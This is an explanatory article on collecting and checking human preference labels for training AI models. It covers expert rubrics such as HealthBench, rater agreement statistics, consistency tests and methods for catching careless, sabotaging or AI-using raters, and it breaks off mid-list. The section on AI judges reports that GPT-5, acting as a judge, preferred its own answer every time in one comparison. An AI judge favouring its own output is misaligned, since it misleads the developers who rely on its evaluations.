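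Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times. In one study, a set of four such answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the set lacks such an answer, a rater who wants one can't choose it, and the dataset doesn't record that preference. The team instead asked a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values. This raised the rate to 60%, although the request didn't mention tradition.

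To test whether the change affects training, the researchers labeled answers to PRISM's prompts with an AI judge that always favored one kind of value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, favored that value hardly more often than before. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers from one model beat the original model on that value roughly 70 to 90% of the time. No human raters took part, and the same AI judge scored the results, but the experiment shows that training on ordinary candidate answers can fail to teach a preference even when every label expresses it.

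### More raters per item or more items

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could have one person judge each of 30,000 pairs, or ten people judge each of 3,000 pairs. None of these studies compares the two plans directly.

When people split 60–40 on a pair, a single label can't show that they disagree. Three raters will all agree 28% of the time, so many contested pairs will still look settled. Ten raters give an estimate of the split with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 60–40 from 80–20. Reducing that error to 5 points takes about 96 raters.

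It is therefore far too expensive to measure disagreement accurately on every pair, but the overall rate across a dataset can be measured cheaply. If two people label each of 1,000 pairs, the share of pairs on which they disagree has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points.

Training benefits more from labeling new pairs than from collecting repeated labels on the same pairs. A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so differences between individual raters can average out, and new pairs cover more subjects. Testing still requires repeated labels, because without them a developer can't check whether the reward model identifies answers that raters disagree about.

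The number of raters is a separate decision. Ten raters who label 3,000 pairs each provide plenty of data but only ten people's views, and PRISM's panels of 10 chose badly more often than its panels of 100. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their study, combines a large pool of raters with some overlap between them. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts. Those shared prompts account for at least 11% of the comparisons, and most of the remaining comparisons came from new conversations.

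## Experts as raters

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI answer recommends a dangerous drug dose in confident, well-organized prose, and 70% of people without medical training prefer it to a correct but clumsier answer. A majority vote of three raters drawn from this group would favor the dangerous answer 78% of the time. With nine raters that rises to 90%, so a single pharmacist might be more reliable than all nine.

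Lay raters can mistake fluent wrong answers for right ones in other fields too. A legal memo can cite a real case that doesn't support its argument, a program can run without errors but expose a password, and a scientific explanation can use a formula that doesn't apply. Expertise matters much less for a birthday message, where the rater knows as much as the user.

Experts can do three different jobs:

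- They can choose between two answers, which gives the reward model the same kind of label as any other rater's choice.
- They can write critiques, from which a generative reward model can learn their reasons.
- They can write rubrics, which an AI judge then applies to answers the experts never see.

When experts choose between answers or critique them, they judge answers that already exist. A rubric written by an expert can score every answer the policy writes to a prompt during training, so an hour of the expert's time covers more answers. But the score doesn't reflect merits or errors that the expert didn't foresee.

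### HealthBench

The main example of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well AI models answer health questions. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

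Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for suggesting an antacid. An answer that recommends both an ambulance and an antacid gets 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

HealthBench is an evaluation, not a training set. Developers can train on its rubrics, but they then need other conversations for a fair test.

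To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, each case being one answer checked against one criterion. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time, so the physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

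By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Both agreement rates were between 55% and 75%, depending on the subject. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.71. A grader that always answered "met" would score 0.44. These results don't cover the criteria written for single conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562 criteria.

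Other AI judges may match clinicians less well. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared five of them with pairs of clinicians who had agreed on the better answer. GPT-5 did worst, and in one comparison it preferred its own answer every time. The paper's own judge reached a kappa of 0.42 at best, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this "substantial", but it is moderate on the scale the paper cites.

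Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Missing information mattered more, as physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked details that someone could have asked for, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Developers can therefore prevent some disagreement by giving raters fuller cases, but most would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

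### Training on physicians' rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held out another 1,000 for testing. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and they varied what the judge received along with the answer.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9 |
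| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| An AI-written rubric | 32.0 |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| An AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The physicians' rubrics beat those an AI wrote unaided, but rubrics an AI wrote with a good reference answer did at least as well as the physicians', even though the test itself used physicians' rubrics, which should have favored the model trained on them. An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing one good answer as by listing criteria. However, the paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, RubricBench, that found a persistent gap between experts' rubrics and AI-written ones.

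In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians corrected rubrics instead of writing them from scratch. The team took 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, and three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric based on the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until both approved. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

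The researchers also condensed recurring criteria into 119 principles, such as admitting the limits of online advice when a diagnosis requires an examination. GPT-5.1 could then use the relevant principles to write a rubric for a new question. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model scored after training on each kind of rubric for the same questions.

| Test | Before training | AI drafts | Physicians' revisions | Principles |
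|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 |

The physicians' revisions of the AI drafts improved six of the paper's seven scores. The safety and ethics score did not improve, although the paper says that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behavior more consistent. Comparing the drafts with the revisions understates the physicians' contribution, because the drafts were already based on their choices.

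The principles did about as well as the revised rubrics. Physicians had helped refine the principles but didn't have to write a rubric for each new question. Adding 16,872 questions with rubrics written this way raised the HealthBench score to 52.9.

Rubrics can fail when a judge applies them badly. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes gave credit for a criterion even after the researchers had removed the required information from the answer. The rubric itself can also be faulty, and *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for this. A clinician reads three to five AI-written notes on the same patient visit, picks the best and the worst, and writes a rubric. An AI then uses the rubric to score both notes three times, to check that the best one scores higher. The test catches bad rubrics, but it is fairly easy to pass because the best and worst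 notes may differ a great deal.

### Expert and lay labels on the same answers

The answer pairs in *ClinAlign* already had labels, mostly from ordinary users, when three physicians judged each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the original labels 60 to 64% of the time, so they disagreed with the earlier raters only somewhat more often than with each other.

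Experts and lay readers can have opposite preferences in creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare human and AI passages. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers favored the quality of the human writing by nearly eight to one, while the other readers favored the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08). Because lay readers agreed so little, a reward model would need many of their labels to learn even what they prefer on average.

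In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges mostly explained their choices by praising text that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote longer explanations and more often cited particular lines. But both groups preferred the AI's writing when it had been fine-tuned on high-quality books, experts 62% of the time and lay judges 69%. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users also both preferred AI answers to those of human therapists.

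None of these comparisons shows how much expert labels improve a reward model, because that would require training one model on expert labels and another on lay labels for the same pairs. MultiPref would allow this because, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers labeled each of its pairs. *ResponseRank* picks one of the four labels at random for training, so it doesn't separate the two groups.

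### The specialists behind HelpSteer3

Nvidia recruited specialists to judge about half of the 40,476 preference pairs in its HelpSteer3 dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Raters needed a relevant degree for the 4,918 pairs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), work experience in software engineering for the 8,857 pairs about code, and fluency in the language for the 8,063 pairs in 13 languages other than English. Two contracting firms found the raters, and three to five people judged each pair. The guidelines told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset provides no evidence of what experts would add on those topics.

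Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones) of 0.89, but the team had first removed outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements, as it did for HelpSteer2. Agreement was almost the same for STEM and code as for general prompts, although the specialists may have had harder pairs.

A reward model trained only on pairs labelled by the code specialists was surprisingly weak at judging code. On the JudgeBench benchmark, it picked the correct program 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the STEM pairs. JudgeBench has just 42 coding pairs, so the difference is five pairs. On RM-Bench, a larger test, the code-only model scored 94.0% when the better answer was also longer or better formatted, but 52.2% when the worse answer was the longer or better formatted one.

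Wang and colleagues point out that they asked coders in their guidelines to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measured only correctness. The coders may have judged the programs well by the guidelines' standard, so a project that hires experts still has to decide what they should judge.

### Disagreement among experts

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health questions. They used the same rubric and instructions, but their agreement (intraclass correlation) was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means identical ratings. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they applied different clinical philosophies, prioritizing safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

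Averaging experts' conflicting ratings can favor an answer that no expert would choose. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a directive answer 5 and a conversational one 1, another does the reverse, and both give a vague mixture 3.5. The mixture has the highest average, 3.5 compared with 3 for each of the others. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common such conflicts are, but their disagreement shows that similar training doesn't guarantee similar judgments.

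Agreement between experts also depends on what they are asked to rate. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed closely on how much answers soothed the user (kappa 0.80), but much less on how much the answers endorsed the user (kappa 0.40).

When disagreement is mostly random, more experts can help. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts rate each simulated counseling session. One expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. If raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k raters is

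kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the reliability of one rater. With ρ = 0.23, three experts reach 0.47 and nine reach 0.73. A stable average can still be a compromise between incompatible views, though, and nine experts cost nine times as much as one.

### What users need

Experts may also prefer answers that most users would find hard to follow. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) classified 63.9% of chatbot users as novices in the subject they were asking about. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated answers to their own earlier questions. Their average satisfaction was 4.01 out of 5 when answers took account of their self-reported expertise and 3.59 when they didn't.

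The physicians' disagreement with the original labels in *ClinAlign* is hard to interpret because on Chatbot Arena, the person who picks the better answer also asked the question. A physician who picks the other answer may have spotted an error, or may have overlooked that the user wanted something simpler. A developer could separate these judgments by having experts check whether answers are correct and safe, and letting users choose among those that pass.

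### Pay and supply

Experts' pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, reports that on December 4, 2026, typical rates for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering lawyers still more. Researchers pay such rates too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), for example, offered its experts $250 an hour.

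*ClinAlign* paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for 632 hours, a total of $15,173. That is $2.16 per pair, but at $300 an hour it would be about $27. The physicians' time averaged a little over five minutes per pair, which seems short if it covers three physicians' choices and at least two reviews of a rubric.

Developers find many experts through companies such as Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project after AI had taken over much of her previous work. Hundreds of people on the project were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took several hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for, which would make it hard to write criteria that suit its users. Mercor paused the project two days after she started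 and then canceled it.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Qualified people may therefore be plentiful, but a degree alone doesn't show that someone has years of practice.

### Helping lay raters instead

A cheaper option is to help lay raters spot errors by giving them sources, more time or AI-written critiques. Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset were allowed to search the web to check facts but not to use AI tools. Nvidia had no comparison group without web access, so its data don't show how much searching improved the labels.

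More time and better sources help most when a rater already suspects a mistake. An AI critique can point out a mistake the rater would have missed, but judging whether the critique is right may require the same knowledge the rater lacked.

An expert's rubric could make rating easier for lay people, because checking whether an answer mentions an ambulance takes less medical knowledge than knowing that it should. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric made AI judges of every size better at telling a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened version, and that the smaller judges gained most. The experiment didn't include lay people, so it doesn't show whether they would benefit as much.

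## Testing whether raters are consistent

A degree or a rubric can improve a rater's judgment, but neither shows that the rater would give an item the same label a week later. Developers usually check labels by measuring agreement, which is how often different raters label an item the same way. Consistency is whether one rater judges the same or equivalent items alike.

Either consistency or agreement between raters can be high while the other is low. Suppose one rater always prefers the shorter of two answers and another always prefers the longer. Both are consistent, but they never agree. Suppose instead that two raters always click on the answer at the top of the screen. They agree on every pair, but if the developer swaps the answers and shows the pairs again, both raters reverse every choice.

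Real raters can also be consistent without agreeing. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters agreed poorly with each other, but when they saw a pair again in reverse order, each rater's two scores differed by at most one point. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the opposite. Two people scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores matched each other (correlation of 0.68) better than either person's new scores matched their own earlier ones.

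Such a result suggests that something changed both raters in the same direction. If their errors were independent, inconsistency would reduce agreement. For example, a rater who picks answer A with probability 0.8 each time repeats a choice 68% of the time and agrees with a similar rater equally often. One possible shared influence is the working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift with a rater's state during the work. If a whole team labels a batch when tired, its members may agree with each other but choose different labels than they would have chosen that morning.

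Labels can be wrong even when agreement and consistency are high. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that raters can agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way. They also report that researchers rarely test consistency, with only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reporting repeat tests.

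### Kappa and alpha

Some agreement is luck, since two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

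Chance agreement is higher when raters use one label most of the time, as HealthBench's physicians did. If two raters each mark 90% of answers as harmless, they will agree by chance in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree in 90% of cases, kappa is only 0.44. A project can therefore report 90% agreement and have a lower kappa than one that reports 73%.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

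α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement if someone randomly shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing, and it can count large disagreements more heavily. With squared differences, a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4. If the average squared difference is 1.2 and shuffling would produce 2.0, alpha is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. Alpha was 0.33 to 0.37 for Qiu and colleagues' raters.

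Both formulas also measure consistency if the two sets of labels come from one person on two occasions.

### Repeated, reversed and reworded items

The most direct test is to show a rater the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that questions whether raters' labels reflect real preferences, describe an inexpensive procedure:

1. Choose 5 to 8% of a rater's items at random, covering the different types of content.
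2. Show them again in a later session, or after at least 20 other items, so that the rater is less likely to remember the first label.
3. Collect at least 15 to 20 repeats from each rater and calculate how often the labels match.
4. Review the work of raters who fall below a chosen threshold.

Twenty repeated comparisons are enough to catch a rater who guesses. If passing requires 15 matches out of 20, a rater who chooses at random passes 2% of the time, while one who makes the same choice again 90% of the time passes 99% of the time. That is too few to rank careful raters, because a measured consistency of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

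On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, that the extra work can also make raters more tired, distracted and careless.

Repeating a comparison exactly won't expose a rater who always clicks on the top answer, because that rater's labels will match every time. The developer can catch this habit by swapping the two answers the second time. A rater who judges the content will still choose the same answer.

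In a rewording test, the rater judges two versions of a prompt or question that mean the same thing. Writing equivalent versions is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "helpful" and "assists the user effectively" as a pair but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because "complete" adds a requirement. They estimate that combining repeats with rewordings adds 15 to 25% to the cost of a project.

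### Items with known answers

A developer can also mix in items whose correct label is certain. Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical answers, which an attentive rater should score as nearly or completely alike.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of known-answer item. The team asked 108 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer helpfully. Three extra items told raters to choose a number within a certain range, and the team excluded the 8 people who failed any of them. Six more were prompts that the team considered clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The remaining 100 raters gave the harmful ones an average of 92 and the harmless ones an average of 7.

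Known-answer items have to be obvious to be fair, so they mostly test attention. A rater can pass them all and still judge borderline cases differently from one day to the next.

### Cycles

A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Developers can look for cycles without repeating any comparison, but one person has to compare every pair in a small set of answers, which takes ten comparisons for five answers. Pooling different people's choices doesn't work, because a majority vote can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

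The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the number of cycles into a coefficient in 1940. For an odd number of answers n and d circular triads (cycles of three answers), it is

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

With an even number of answers, n³ − 4n replaces n³ − n. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. For five answers with one circular triad, the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

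With five answers, a rater who guesses has an expected coefficient of 0.5, whereas guessing gives an expected kappa of zero. The five answers form ten groups of three, and random choices turn a quarter of these groups into cycles on average, or 2.5 cycles. A guesser also has a 12% chance of producing no cycles, so the developer needs each rater to compare several sets of answers.

A careful rater can still produce a cycle by preferring A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its tone. Nor does the absence of cycles show that a rater was careful, because someone who always chooses the longest answer never produces one. The test also requires raters to compare each pair separately. InstructGPT's raters ranked the answers from best to worst, which rules out cycles even if a rater was unsure about half of the positions.

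### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If several people label each item, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without repeats or known answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene algorithm, from 1979, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It is a form of expectation-maximization, the same back-and-forth procedure that can sort raters into types. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels:

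1. Start with a guess at the true label of each pair, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater gives each label when A is really better, when B is better and when they are tied. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the confusion matrices, and how common each true label is overall, to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair.
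4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better, ties don't occur, and, by current estimates, one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better, so A is better with probability 0.144/0.18, or 80%. A majority vote would have chosen B. In the next round, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

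The confusion matrix can also describe habits, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. A simpler approach gives each rater a single number c inside the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(c × [r(A) − r(B)])

When two answers' scores differ by 1, a rater with c = 3 chooses the better answer 95% of the time, a rater with c = 1 does so 73% of the time, and a rater with c = 0 guesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that c stays the same in every context, so it can't describe someone who is careful with code but careless with poetry.

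Huang and colleagues used the estimated labels to train policies, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They tested this with DPO and two related methods, on two language models and two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their method had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, and 8 of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, it did better in 10 of the 12.

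Better knowledge of the raters explains only part of this. The algorithm classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary vote-counting, and the team dropped all ties before training. The new policies therefore learned from clearer pairs. When the team instead dropped the pairs that raters had felt least confident about, DPO's Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about halfway to the 46.6% the full method reached. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters either, so the researchers treated every first label as one person's, every second label as another's, and so on. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that the method can tell good raters from bad ones.

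Dawid-Skene also assumes that each pair has one true label and that raters make errors independently. If most raters share a bias, the algorithm will treat the biased labels as true and the raters without the bias as unreliable. It can also treat a minority of raters as unreliable because their values differ from the majority's.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. Neither dataset was built for repeat tests, so they used a text-similarity model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more out of 100. Scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%).

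Both figures include differences that a careful rater might well make. In PRISM, the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

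The three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words are a fairer test. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Careless raters can't explain all of this, since the average score for the two versions also differed by 15 points and everyone in the data had passed the attention checks.

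In the most striking case in PRISM, a rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. PRISM's participants often saw several answers side by side, so a score could depend partly on the other answers, but that seems unlikely to explain a 90-point difference.

The 15-point threshold is arbitrary, and the results depend on it. In a larger pool of PRISM pairs, 54% counted as inconsistent with that threshold, but only 21% did when the threshold was twice the standard deviation of the rater's own score differences. For PluriHarms, the same change reduced the rate from 37% to 15%. The larger PRISM pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which would explain why its 54% rate is so much higher than 19.9%.

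### Four causes and their treatments

The researchers then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. They sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater has no real preference | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the labels or give them less weight |
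| The rater forms a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question, for instance by having raters score each quality separately |
| The measurement went wrong | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters for attention |
| The rater has a real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Keep the labels for training and allow for different views |

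A developer who deletes inconsistent labels will also delete many difficult cases. A rater could reasonably find the answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. A clearer instruction about how chatbots should handle such questions would help more than a new rater.

The classification is tentative because it covers only 44 cases and nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The researchers inferred the causes from the content, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. This method almost guaranteed that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be classified as "no real preference", although a rater who was briefly distracted would have left the same record.

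Repeat tests also can't detect when raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret such words.

### What filtering by consistency changes

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

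inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random groups of that rater's scores

If someone's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 400, and their scores for random groups of the same number of prompts have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. In an analysis described in the paper's appendix, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of the 150 prompts was harmful. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 prompts (7%) when only the less consistent half did. The 11% is the better estimate of the effect of filtering out inconsistent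 raters. The paper reports that filtering changed 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure matches the two results added together. Some of the changes would probably occur with any half of the raters, because the dataset was designed to include many borderline prompts.

The ratio is also a questionable measure of consistency. Prompts on one theme range from mild to dangerous, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a score of 90, including a request for safety advice, gets a low ratio. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter. If a developer kept only those raters, the reward model might learn to penalize helpful answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

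Developers can't avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people, because age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. The variance between themes was about four and a half times the variance between raters, which is a reason to look for prompts that produce unstable scores before looking for raters who give them.

Nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, but they weighted raters by estimated accuracy rather than by how consistently they repeated their own judgments, and their methods didn't train a separate reward model.

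### Raters who guess, sabotage or use AI

In September 2026, Cox described how companies try to catch contractors on OpenAI projects who use AI to do their work. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. According to one internal document, AI-detection software is unreliable, and reviewers should neither use it nor tell contractors what made them suspicious. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox a dismissal letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, says it removes anyone confirmed to have used AI on a task.

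The contractor who guessed or picked the worst answers wondered whether the bad labels made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating the same material. Cox doesn't say whether this contractor had worked on OpenAI's models.

Bad labels do limited damage if they are spread thinly. Suppose 95% of careful raters prefer A to B, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.9. If one label in ten is random, the gap falls to about 2.3, and if one in ten is deliberately wrong, it falls to 1.8. The reward model still scores A higher. But many datasets have only one label per pair, and if a saboteur labels most of the pairs on some subject, the reward model can learn the wrong preferences on that subject.

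Each kind of bad rater fails different tests:

| Rater | Exact repeats | Reversed order | Known answers | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Half match | Half match | Half right | Many |
| Always picks the top answer | All match | None match | About half right | Many, if the order is random |
| Always picks the worse answer | Nearly all match | Nearly all match | Nearly all wrong | Few |
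| Copies an AI's choice | Most match | Most match, unless the AI favors one position | Right wherever the AI is right | Few |

A saboteur who knows which answer is better can be as consistent as the best rater, so repeated questions and checks for preference cycles won't detect the sabotage. Questions with known answers expose it immediately. The Dawid-Skene model can even use the saboteur's labels, because a rater who is wrong 95% of the time is nearly as informative as one who is right 95% of the time. A rater who switches between sabotage and guessing is less useful, but will still do badly on questions with known answers.

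Raters who rely on AI are hard to catch with consistency checks, because a model can be more consistent than a person. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and GPT-4o each sorted the same news articles by topic twice. The person's two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80, and GPT-4o's with an alpha of 0.93. A developer who rewarded only consistency would have preferred a rater who copied GPT-4o's answers to the person who labeled the articles themselves.

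Copying also defeats methods that depend on agreement. Suppose one rater with 90% accuracy chooses A, and three with 80% accuracy choose B. Dawid-Skene treats the three labels as independent and gives B an 88% probability of being better. If all three raters copied the same chatbot, their labels should count as one, and A has a 69% probability of being better. As more raters copy the chatbot, they appear more reliable and the honest rater appears less so.

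Known-answer items can help detect raters who rely on chatbots if the developer chooses items that popular chatbots get wrong. The developer can also run several chatbots on the same items and check whether a rater's choices, including the mistakes, match one chatbot's unusually closely. A click on A or B records only the choice and the time it took, while a written critique also lets reviewers examine wording and typing speed, which can show where the text came from.

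## Finding contradictory labels in a dataset

Repeat tests and known-answer items only work while the raters are still on the project. A developer with a finished dataset usually has one label per pair and no way to contact the rater, so any conflicts will be between the labels of similar records. In one HelpSteer2 record, a student asks for studies on systems for reporting road problems, and the chatbot lists articles that researchers could not verify. That answer has the top helpfulness rating, 4. In another record, the chatbot answers a similar request with invented statistics and is rated 1. A reward model trained on both records learns to give invented evidence a high score in one case and a low score in the other.

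Comparing every record with every other would be far too slow, because a dataset of 160,800 records has about 13 billion pairs. The developer needs a fast way to choose which records to compare.

### Similar records as examples

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, describe a method developed at Google that makes this choice with a language model. Language models tend to follow the pattern of an example in their prompt. If an example of how a rater judged a similar case makes a record's own label look less likely, the two labels may reflect different standards. On HH-RLHF, the method works as follows:

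1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. The program uses these lists to find the 15 nearest neighbors of each record.
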